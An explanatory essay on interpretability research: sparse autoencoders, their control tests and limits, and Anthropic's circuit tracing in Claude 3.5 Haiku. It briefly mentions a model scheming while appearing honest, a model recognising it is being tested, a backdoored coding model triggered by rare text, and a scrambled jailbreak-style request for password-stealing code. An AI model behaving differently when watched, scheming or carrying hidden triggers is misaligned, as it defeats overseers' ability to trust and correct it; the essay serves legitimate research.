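Both teams expected a full dictionary to be enormous. OpenAI wrote that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might require billions or trillions of features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features in even the one layer they had studied. They wrote that finding all the features in all the layers with their methods would take much more compute than training Claude had, which they called untenable.

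A rough calculation supports them. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 numbers per token. An SAE with a billion entries needs 12,288 weights per entry in the encoder and another 12,288 in the decoder, or about 25 trillion in total. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so an SAE this size for a single layer would be about 140 times as large as the model.

Training compute grows faster than the number of entries, because a larger dictionary also needs more text. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens required grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Going from 16 million to a billion entries, an increase of about 60 times, would therefore take about 15 times as many tokens and 900 times the compute. This is probably an underestimate, because they expected the trend to break at some point, since otherwise each entry would eventually have almost no training examples. Both teams suggested designs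 that use only part of the dictionary for each token, which would greatly reduce the compute that large dictionaries need.

These estimates also assume that features are single directions, and some may not be. The circles that represent numbers in modular addition are two-dimensional, and a dictionary of directions can only approximate a circle by placing entries around it. If one entry is active at a time, four evenly spaced entries leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5%, and sixteen leave 1.3%. Adding entries therefore keeps reducing the error even though there is only one circle to find. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how such curved structures affect the returns to larger dictionaries. If these structures are common, the number of entries is a poor measure of how many concepts researchers have found.

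### Dictionaries at every layer

The SAEs for Claude and GPT-4 each covered one point in the network. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues released in August 2024, comes much closer to covering "every stage". For the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, it has SAEs at three places in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. Llama Scope, from another group, covers the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

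SAEs trained on attention outputs describe the information that heads have moved to a token. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained such SAEs on several models and used them to examine every head in GPT-2 small. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads had several unrelated roles. The heads in the indirect object circuit may therefore have roles in other sentences that names such as "name mover" don't describe.

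Gemma Scope has no dictionaries for the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine where a head copies from, or for the neurons inside the MLP blocks. So even after its release, Sharkey and colleagues knew of no attempt to cover all of a model's activations.

The residual stream after a layer is the previous stream plus the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP blocks. The SAE reconstructions of these three parts also don't add up to the reconstruction of their sum, because each SAE makes its own errors. Engels and colleagues tested whether the SAEs for the three parts could make up for the error of the SAE for the sum. In the layer they examined, linear formulas based on the three SAEs' outputs predicted no more than about 10% of that error.

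Replacing one activation at a time also doesn't show the effect of replacing all of them at once. Every SAE after the first would then receive activations that earlier SAEs had distorted, and it wasn't trained on such activations. SAEs that each do well alone may therefore not combine into a working copy of the model.

A bigger omission, which Sharkey and colleagues pointed out, is that the dictionaries describe a model's activations at particular layers but not the computation that leads from one layer's activations to another's. This would be true even if every reconstruction were perfect. For example, one of Templeton and colleagues' prompts asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. If a dictionary for an early layer had an active entry for Bryant and one for a later layer had an active entry for California, the dictionaries still wouldn't show how the model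 got from Bryant to California.

Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each entry affected the answer and confirmed many of these estimates by ablation. But the estimates connect an entry to the final output, not to the entries in the next layer. Two dictionaries with 16,384 entries each have about 268 million possible connections between them. If about 60 entries are active in each, only about 3,600 of these connections matter for a given token. Tracing one answer in detail may therefore be feasible even if a general account of all the connections is not.

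Templeton and colleagues also believed that large models often compute a feature partly in one layer and partly in the next, because little in training favors keeping it in one layer. A dictionary trained on the earlier layer may represent the unfinished feature badly or not at all. They expected a similar problem with attention, where several heads may share one function.

### The state of the art in 2025 and 2026

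In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers all sizes of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for every layer, as well as transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input and so describe a step of the computation, not just a state. Anthropic used a related design to trace interactions between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

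Anyone can now download dictionaries for every layer of open models of this size. The remaining obstacles are that the dictionaries don't fully reconstruct the model's activations, that nobody can interpret some of the entries, and that the interpretable entries may not correspond to anything the model uses. Anthropic posted a new version of the Claude 3 Sonnet study in May 2026. Its abstract says that the set of features is incomplete and that the researchers "lack rigorous methods" for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

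## Control tests of sparse autoencoders

An SAE produces a dictionary from any activations it is trained on, and some entries in any large dictionary will look meaningful. An interpretable entry may therefore reflect something the model learned, or only something about the text and the method. To distinguish these, researchers can run a control in which they repeat the analysis on an untrained network, or with a partly random dictionary, and check whether the results get worse.

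### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They then replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which destroyed its ability to predict text, and trained new SAEs on the randomized models.

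The researchers took 100 entries from each SAE and had another language model describe them. They then gave that model texts with some words marked, and it judged from the description whether the entry was active on those words. For the largest model tested, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one, though the gap was wider for small models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

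The test can thus detect noise, but it hardly distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. This can happen because text has a sparse structure of its own. A network with random weights still gives the word "Paris" the same embedding every time, and random layers change that embedding without necessarily mixing it up with those of other words. An SAE can then find an entry that is active on "Paris" and easy to describe, although the network has learned nothing about Paris. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found that random layers preserve sparse structure and may even strengthen it. They did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

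The scores also didn't reflect a difference between the trained and random networks. In the trained models, entries in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random networks entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more. The paper's current title is therefore more accurate than its first, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

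Other controls came out better for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores did differ between trained and random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Chess may be a fairer test, since a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't tied to a single token the way "Paris" is.

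### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and introduced randomness into the SAE. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known, random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of about 20 of these directions. They trained four SAE designs on this data, each with as many dictionary entries as there were directions.

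When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all from among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a close variant that limits the number of active entries per batch of activations instead of per activation, recovered 3 of 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while containing almost none of the features that produced them.

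These results also support the view that the problem lies in particular designs rather than in SAEs in general. However, TopK's advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random TopK SAEs did nearly as well as the fully trained version.

For the real test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 entries each. In one version, they fixed every entry's direction at a random value and trained only the encoder, which determines when the entry is active. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder. In a third, they let each decoder direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.) These are the results for BatchTopK:

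| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how accurately the single best entry detects a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. Guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping entries can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

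The paper's summary that its baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, but no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on all three. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on variance explained.

The version that came closest is also less random than it seems. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a real feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit leaves a lot of room for learning. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with a real feature. Under that limit, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to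 0.68, which suggests that the scores depend only weakly on what the SAE learns.

Automatically written descriptions scored 0.88 for the SAE with nearly fixed directions and 0.90 for the trained one, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses such scores as evidence. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and a test that picks the best entry will find them. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs, and their data support this.

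### The same model with a different seed

If features belong to the model, two SAEs trained on it in the same way should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

A program then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of entries that met this test was 42% for an SAE with 32,768 entries on Pythia 160M and 30% for one with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B.

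Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of entries found in a single dictionary. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good descriptions, such as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", so any single run probably misses many interpretable features. Larger dictionaries overlapped less across runs, whereas we would expect them to overlap more if they were converging on one true list.

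SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of strengths agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for small dictionaries of the older kind on GPT-2. The design that did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data is therefore one of the less reproducible ones. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so similarities between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may partly come from their shared starting point.

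Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account. For each entry, they estimated the chance that a similar one would appear in another run. Most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable entries. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text and had little effect individually. Taken together, the unstable entries occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual entries differed.

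This makes seed dependence much less worrying when the goal is to find a model's main features, but it is less reassuring for ruling out a hidden fault. In the earlier example of a coding model that writes insecure code for one bank, the trigger was rare text, so a feature for it could easily be among the unstable ones.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of the dictionary is another arbitrary choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether SAEs of any size find what they called a canonical list of features, one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

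The first method, stitching, adds entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. For GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". Most of these unmatched entries improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

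Other entries in the larger dictionaries were combinations of entries in the smaller ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine can have a single entry for each combination. If the activation is the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1, the separate entries have strengths that sum to 2, while a combined entry of length 1 has a strength of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the combined entry, even though colour and shape are the simpler units.

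To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 entries. For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the entries that made up a direction, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

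The parts are informative, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists, so the result doesn't prove that the model has no unit for Einstein himself. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. They advised researchers to try several SAE sizes and use the one that suits the task.

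That advice is sensible for practical work, but it undermines Elhage and colleagues' 2022 safety argument for a full list of features. If the list changes with the seed and the size of the dictionary, a claim about "every feature" applies only to the features in one dictionary.

### Features with exceptions

A larger dictionary can split a feature harmlessly. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one entry is active on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Anyone who finds both can use them together.

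Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more troublesome kind of splitting. An entry in another Gemma Scope SAE appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A different entry, for the word "short", is active instead, and its direction contains a small component of "starts with S". They call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed part of the general one.

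As with the blue square, this happens because it reduces the number of entries needed. The word "short" always starts with S, so an ideal dictionary would use two entries each time it occurs, one for the word and one for its first letter. If the "short" entry also includes the first letter, that entry alone gives an equally good reconstruction. The researchers confirmed this in an artificial case with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the researchers made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, the entry for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

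"A is for Absorption" tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses the absorbed component. The paper prompted the model for the first letter of words, with prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", and ablated one SAE entry at a time. For "short", ablating the "short" entry damaged the answer far more than ablating any other. Ablating it had almost no effect once the "starts with S" component had been removed from the entry's direction. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in the "short" entry.

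Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs tested, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count included only clear cases, in which one specific entry had taken over completely, so the true rate is probably higher. None of the SAEs detected first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers train on labelled examples to recognise a concept from the model's activations.

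The same mechanism could affect entries that matter more than spelling, such as one for deception. If the dictionary also had an entry for deception about money, the general entry might be inactive in those cases. A researcher who looked only at texts on which the general entry was active would miss them. One newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains small dictionaries nested inside a large one, which pushes the small ones to keep general features intact. But it was also one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

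### Curves cut into pieces

An SAE has to cover curved features, such as the circles for numbers in modular addition, with many straight directions, and the sparsity penalty favors using more of them than necessary. Four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct any point on a circle exactly if two can be active together. On a circle of radius 1, their strengths sum to 1.27 on average. The average falls to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced entries and to 1.006 with 24, because every point lies close to some entry. The extra entries add no information about the circle, since four already reconstruct it perfectly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle and found this slight gain from dividing it more finely.

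*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports many curved structures in a real language model. SAEs often split these into separate dictionary entries, each detecting a small range of values. Some stretches of a curve had more entries than they needed, and others had several that overlapped. Each entry might get a good description, such as "numbers around 40", but the dictionary does not show that the entries form a single curve. Looking for entries with similar directions, as earlier researchers had done, does not always recover the curve.

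Curves may also help explain why runs with different seeds give different results. Paulo and Belrose suggested that different runs could divide the same curved structure differently.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best tool available. In 2025, several groups tested this by comparing SAEs with less compute-intensive methods on a practical task.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing across more than a hundred datasets. They chose conditions where ordinary probes struggle and a ready-made list of concepts should help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. Probes built on SAE entries sometimes beat the ordinary methods on a particular dataset. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the most promising method each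 time gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes detected it almost perfectly, while no single SAE entry was good enough even on the training data. Combinations of about 20 entries worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between them and the linear probes.

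The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and these probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The reconstructions had therefore lost some information about harmful intent. After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but continued it, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

For steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations, the standard comparison is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It gives a model an instruction, such as writing a poem, while the steering method tries to bring in a concept, such as baseball. Another model rates the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three,

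$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}$$

so a text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one that leaves out the concept scores 0. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and by far the best method was to ask the model in the prompt to mention the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that poor labels were partly responsible for this. A language model had written the descriptions of the SAE entries in the comparison, and many were poor guides to the effect of amplifying the entry. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched entries to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose the steering strength separately for each entry. On several sites, SAEs then did about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

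Their paper's title says SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but prompting still scored higher overall. Some of the gain came from selecting good entries, since the selected entries steered better than random ones even with their old labels. The method also needs thousands of posts that people have already tagged, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt its value in products. They recommend it mainly as a way to check what an entry does, and for that purpose their results are encouraging.

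### Discovering unknown concepts

All these comparisons arguably favour the simpler methods. Training a probe requires knowing which concept to look for and having labelled examples of it, whereas training an SAE requires neither. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

The negative results themselves offer some evidence that SAEs may help generate ideas, though they aren't the only way to do so. While Google DeepMind's team was testing SAEs as detectors, the entries its probes relied on quickly revealed accidental patterns in the dataset, which the team then removed. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, but once they looked, they found similar results with simple methods.

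I think the best case for SAEs is that they help researchers discover features, and this holds even if their dictionaries are incomplete and depend on the random seed. A researcher who finds one real, unexpected feature has learned something and can check it by ablation. But finding features can't show that none are left to find, so anyone who defends SAEs this way gives up the claim that they can explain every stage of a model.

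### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Disappointment with SAEs contributed to a wider disagreement about what the field should attempt. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped trying to reverse engineer models completely and were starting from specific safety problems instead. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

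Their first reason was that progress was slow, and complete understanding still seemed far away while powerful AI might arrive soon. Their second was that researchers who study a model without a concrete task can easily fool themselves. They therefore wanted to measure progress on proxy tasks, such as finding a secret that someone has trained into a model. These tasks have a clear outcome and stand in for the real goal. SAEs are an example of the danger, since they scored well on reconstruction and interpretability before anyone showed that ordinary probes could beat them.

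The third reason was that simple methods often work. One of their examples was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used steering to weaken this recognition and see whether the model would then behave worse. They didn't need a full account of the model to do this.

Gao defended the older goal in the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a confusing or wrong picture. A proper debugger reveals many false assumptions at once, including some that the programmer didn't know she was making. This difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be honest or may only be acting honestly while it schemes.

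Gao also argued that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know whether it will still work on a new system, or at least to foresee its failure. They can't foresee such a failure from a probe's good results on today's models. He also disputed the claim that the ambitious programme lacks a measure of progress. Researchers can track the size of the smallest circuit they can find that still does its task under strict ablation, as his group had done with models trained to have mostly zero weights.

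Nanda worked on several of the critical studies in this section, and Gao led the work on GPT-4's dictionary. They disagree more about what to do next than about the evidence. The control tests count against one method of decomposing activations, so Gao can accept them all and still look for a better one. Nanda's side has the stronger case on timing, because near-term usefulness doesn't depend on a breakthrough. But its proxy tasks share a weakness with Anthropic's 2027 target, since planted problems may be easier to find than real ones.

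## Tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Dictionaries of features don't show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic published two papers on this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for mapping how features affect each other on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The researchers also used a small 18-layer research model, and some of the most informative measurements come from it rather than from Haiku.

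### Replacing the MLP blocks

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP block, whereas each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the features at that layer have the strengths

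$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ is the sum of what all features up to that layer contribute:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

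Letting features write to later layers makes the explanations shorter. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model should answer "Denmark". Training a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through a series of seven features that all meant Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the series to features in the first layer.

The researchers replaced every MLP block at once with the transcoder's predictions. In the resulting "replacement model", errors can build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude the easiest cases, the researchers kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

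### An attribution graph for one prompt

A replacement that gives a different output from the model on half of these prompts does not reliably show how the model works. The researchers therefore built a corrected version for each prompt they studied. They added an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the real output minus the prediction. They also fixed the attention weights and the divisors used for rescaling at the values the original model had computed on that prompt. The corrected version exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt, but because the error terms make up for whatever the features miss, this match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

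Freezing these quantities makes the effects of features additive. Between one feature and a later one, there is now nothing but multiplication by fixed matrices, so the contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$c_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.5. The Texas feature therefore contributes 2 to the "Austin" feature's input. If a feature for capitals contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the three contributions add up to the total input of 4. An attribution graph shows all such contributions as arrows between the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs.

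Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program prunes it. The program takes the absolute values of the contributions and rescales them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group those with similar roles. On one prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they mattered there only because the word starts with D.

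### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach the same answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from Dallas to "Austin" in the attribution graph. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group then jointly activated features that promote "Austin". The second route led directly from Dallas to "Austin". Another feature, in a late layer, lowered the score of "Austin", much like the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers suspected that such features regulate the model's confidence.

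The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the group that promotes capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals directly, Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

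In the most convincing test, the researchers ran a matching prompt about Oakland and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California features in their place, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

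These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons. First, the researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original strength, because setting it to zero did not change the output enough. They suspected that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Second, some of the effects inside the model were guaranteed in advance. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same arithmetic that produced the arrow between them, so observing it confirms little. The effects further along the chain are real tests, and the change in Haiku's answer is the best of them.

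Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry for the two-step route in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of analysis.

### How much a graph accounts for

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from that quarter and wrote that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

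Ameisen and colleagues also gave individual graphs two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens instead of error terms. It is unrelated to circuit completeness, the test used on GPT-2 small. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error term. For the 18-layer model's graph of "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

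The replacement score is lower than completeness because the influence lost to error terms accumulates at each step back to the prompt. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and the rest from an error term, and that feature gets 80% of its own input from the prompt. Completeness is 0.80, but only 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the influence on the output leads back to the prompt. Using a separate transcoder for each layer makes these chains longer. On the same prompt, completeness was then almost unchanged at 0.78, while the replacement score fell to 0.37.

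Pruning removes still more. These are the figures for a graph of a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the papers are even simpler, because the researchers picked out the parts they found interesting. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, since the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". The scores for the full graphs are shares of influence on one output and can't be converted into a share of the model.

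On some prompts, the error terms hide nearly all of the computation. In one case, the researchers asked Haiku for software that steals passwords, using irregular capitals and jumbled letters in the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Transcoders are trained on ordinary text and probably do worst on strange text, which is unfortunate because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

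A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and they are active by default. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress them, and Haiku answers. Explaining why it answers requires knowing why the features for declining were off. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they artificially activated the features for known answers, Haiku claimed that Batkin plays chess. This kind of comparison works only if the researcher has some idea of what might have been suppressed.

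Tracing a computation mostly takes human time. A trained researcher can spot the main mechanism in a good graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives a figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, a thousand prompts would occupy one researcher for about a year. Small models require less computing than one might expect. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 would need about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

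### Unexplained attention

The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. It keeps the attention weights fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. When the researchers gave Haiku the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph attributed the answer "Sally" only to the earlier "Sally" in the text. It did not show how induction heads match "Aunt" with its earlier occurrence, so on this prompt the newer method explained less than the 2021 work did.

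In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Through further manual analysis, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features affected the answer. The researchers' explanation of how the model used them to direct attention remained partly a guess.

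One can see what a fuller explanation would require from the formula for attention. Before the model turns them into weights, a head computes a score for each pair of tokens, which is, apart from a constant factor,

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are each a sum of features, then $s_{ij}$ is a sum with one term for every pairing of a feature from one token with a feature from the other. For "Aunt Sally", the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt" should contribute a large term. But with a hundred active features per token, there are 10,000 pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads, in which case looking at one head alone is misleading. Ameisen and colleagues suggested training dictionaries on the attention layers to make this manageable, and considered it one of the most important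 directions for future work.

### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

Even a replacement with no error terms could be the wrong explanation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compared the problem to sorting a list, which many algorithms do equally well. He used a toy model to illustrate how a transcoder might match an MLP block's outputs through a mechanism the block does not use.

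Cross-layer transcoders are especially open to this problem because their features can skip layers. Take a small network with three inputs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each either 0 or 1, which checks in two steps whether all three are on:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(a + z - 1)$$

A cross-layer feature can read all three inputs at the first layer and write the answer straight into the second:

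$$b = \text{ReLU}(x + y + z - 2)$$

Both formulas give the same $b$ on all eight possible inputs, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but intervening on $a$ can. With all three inputs on, setting $a$ to zero changes the network's output from 1 to 0, while the one-step version still gives 1.

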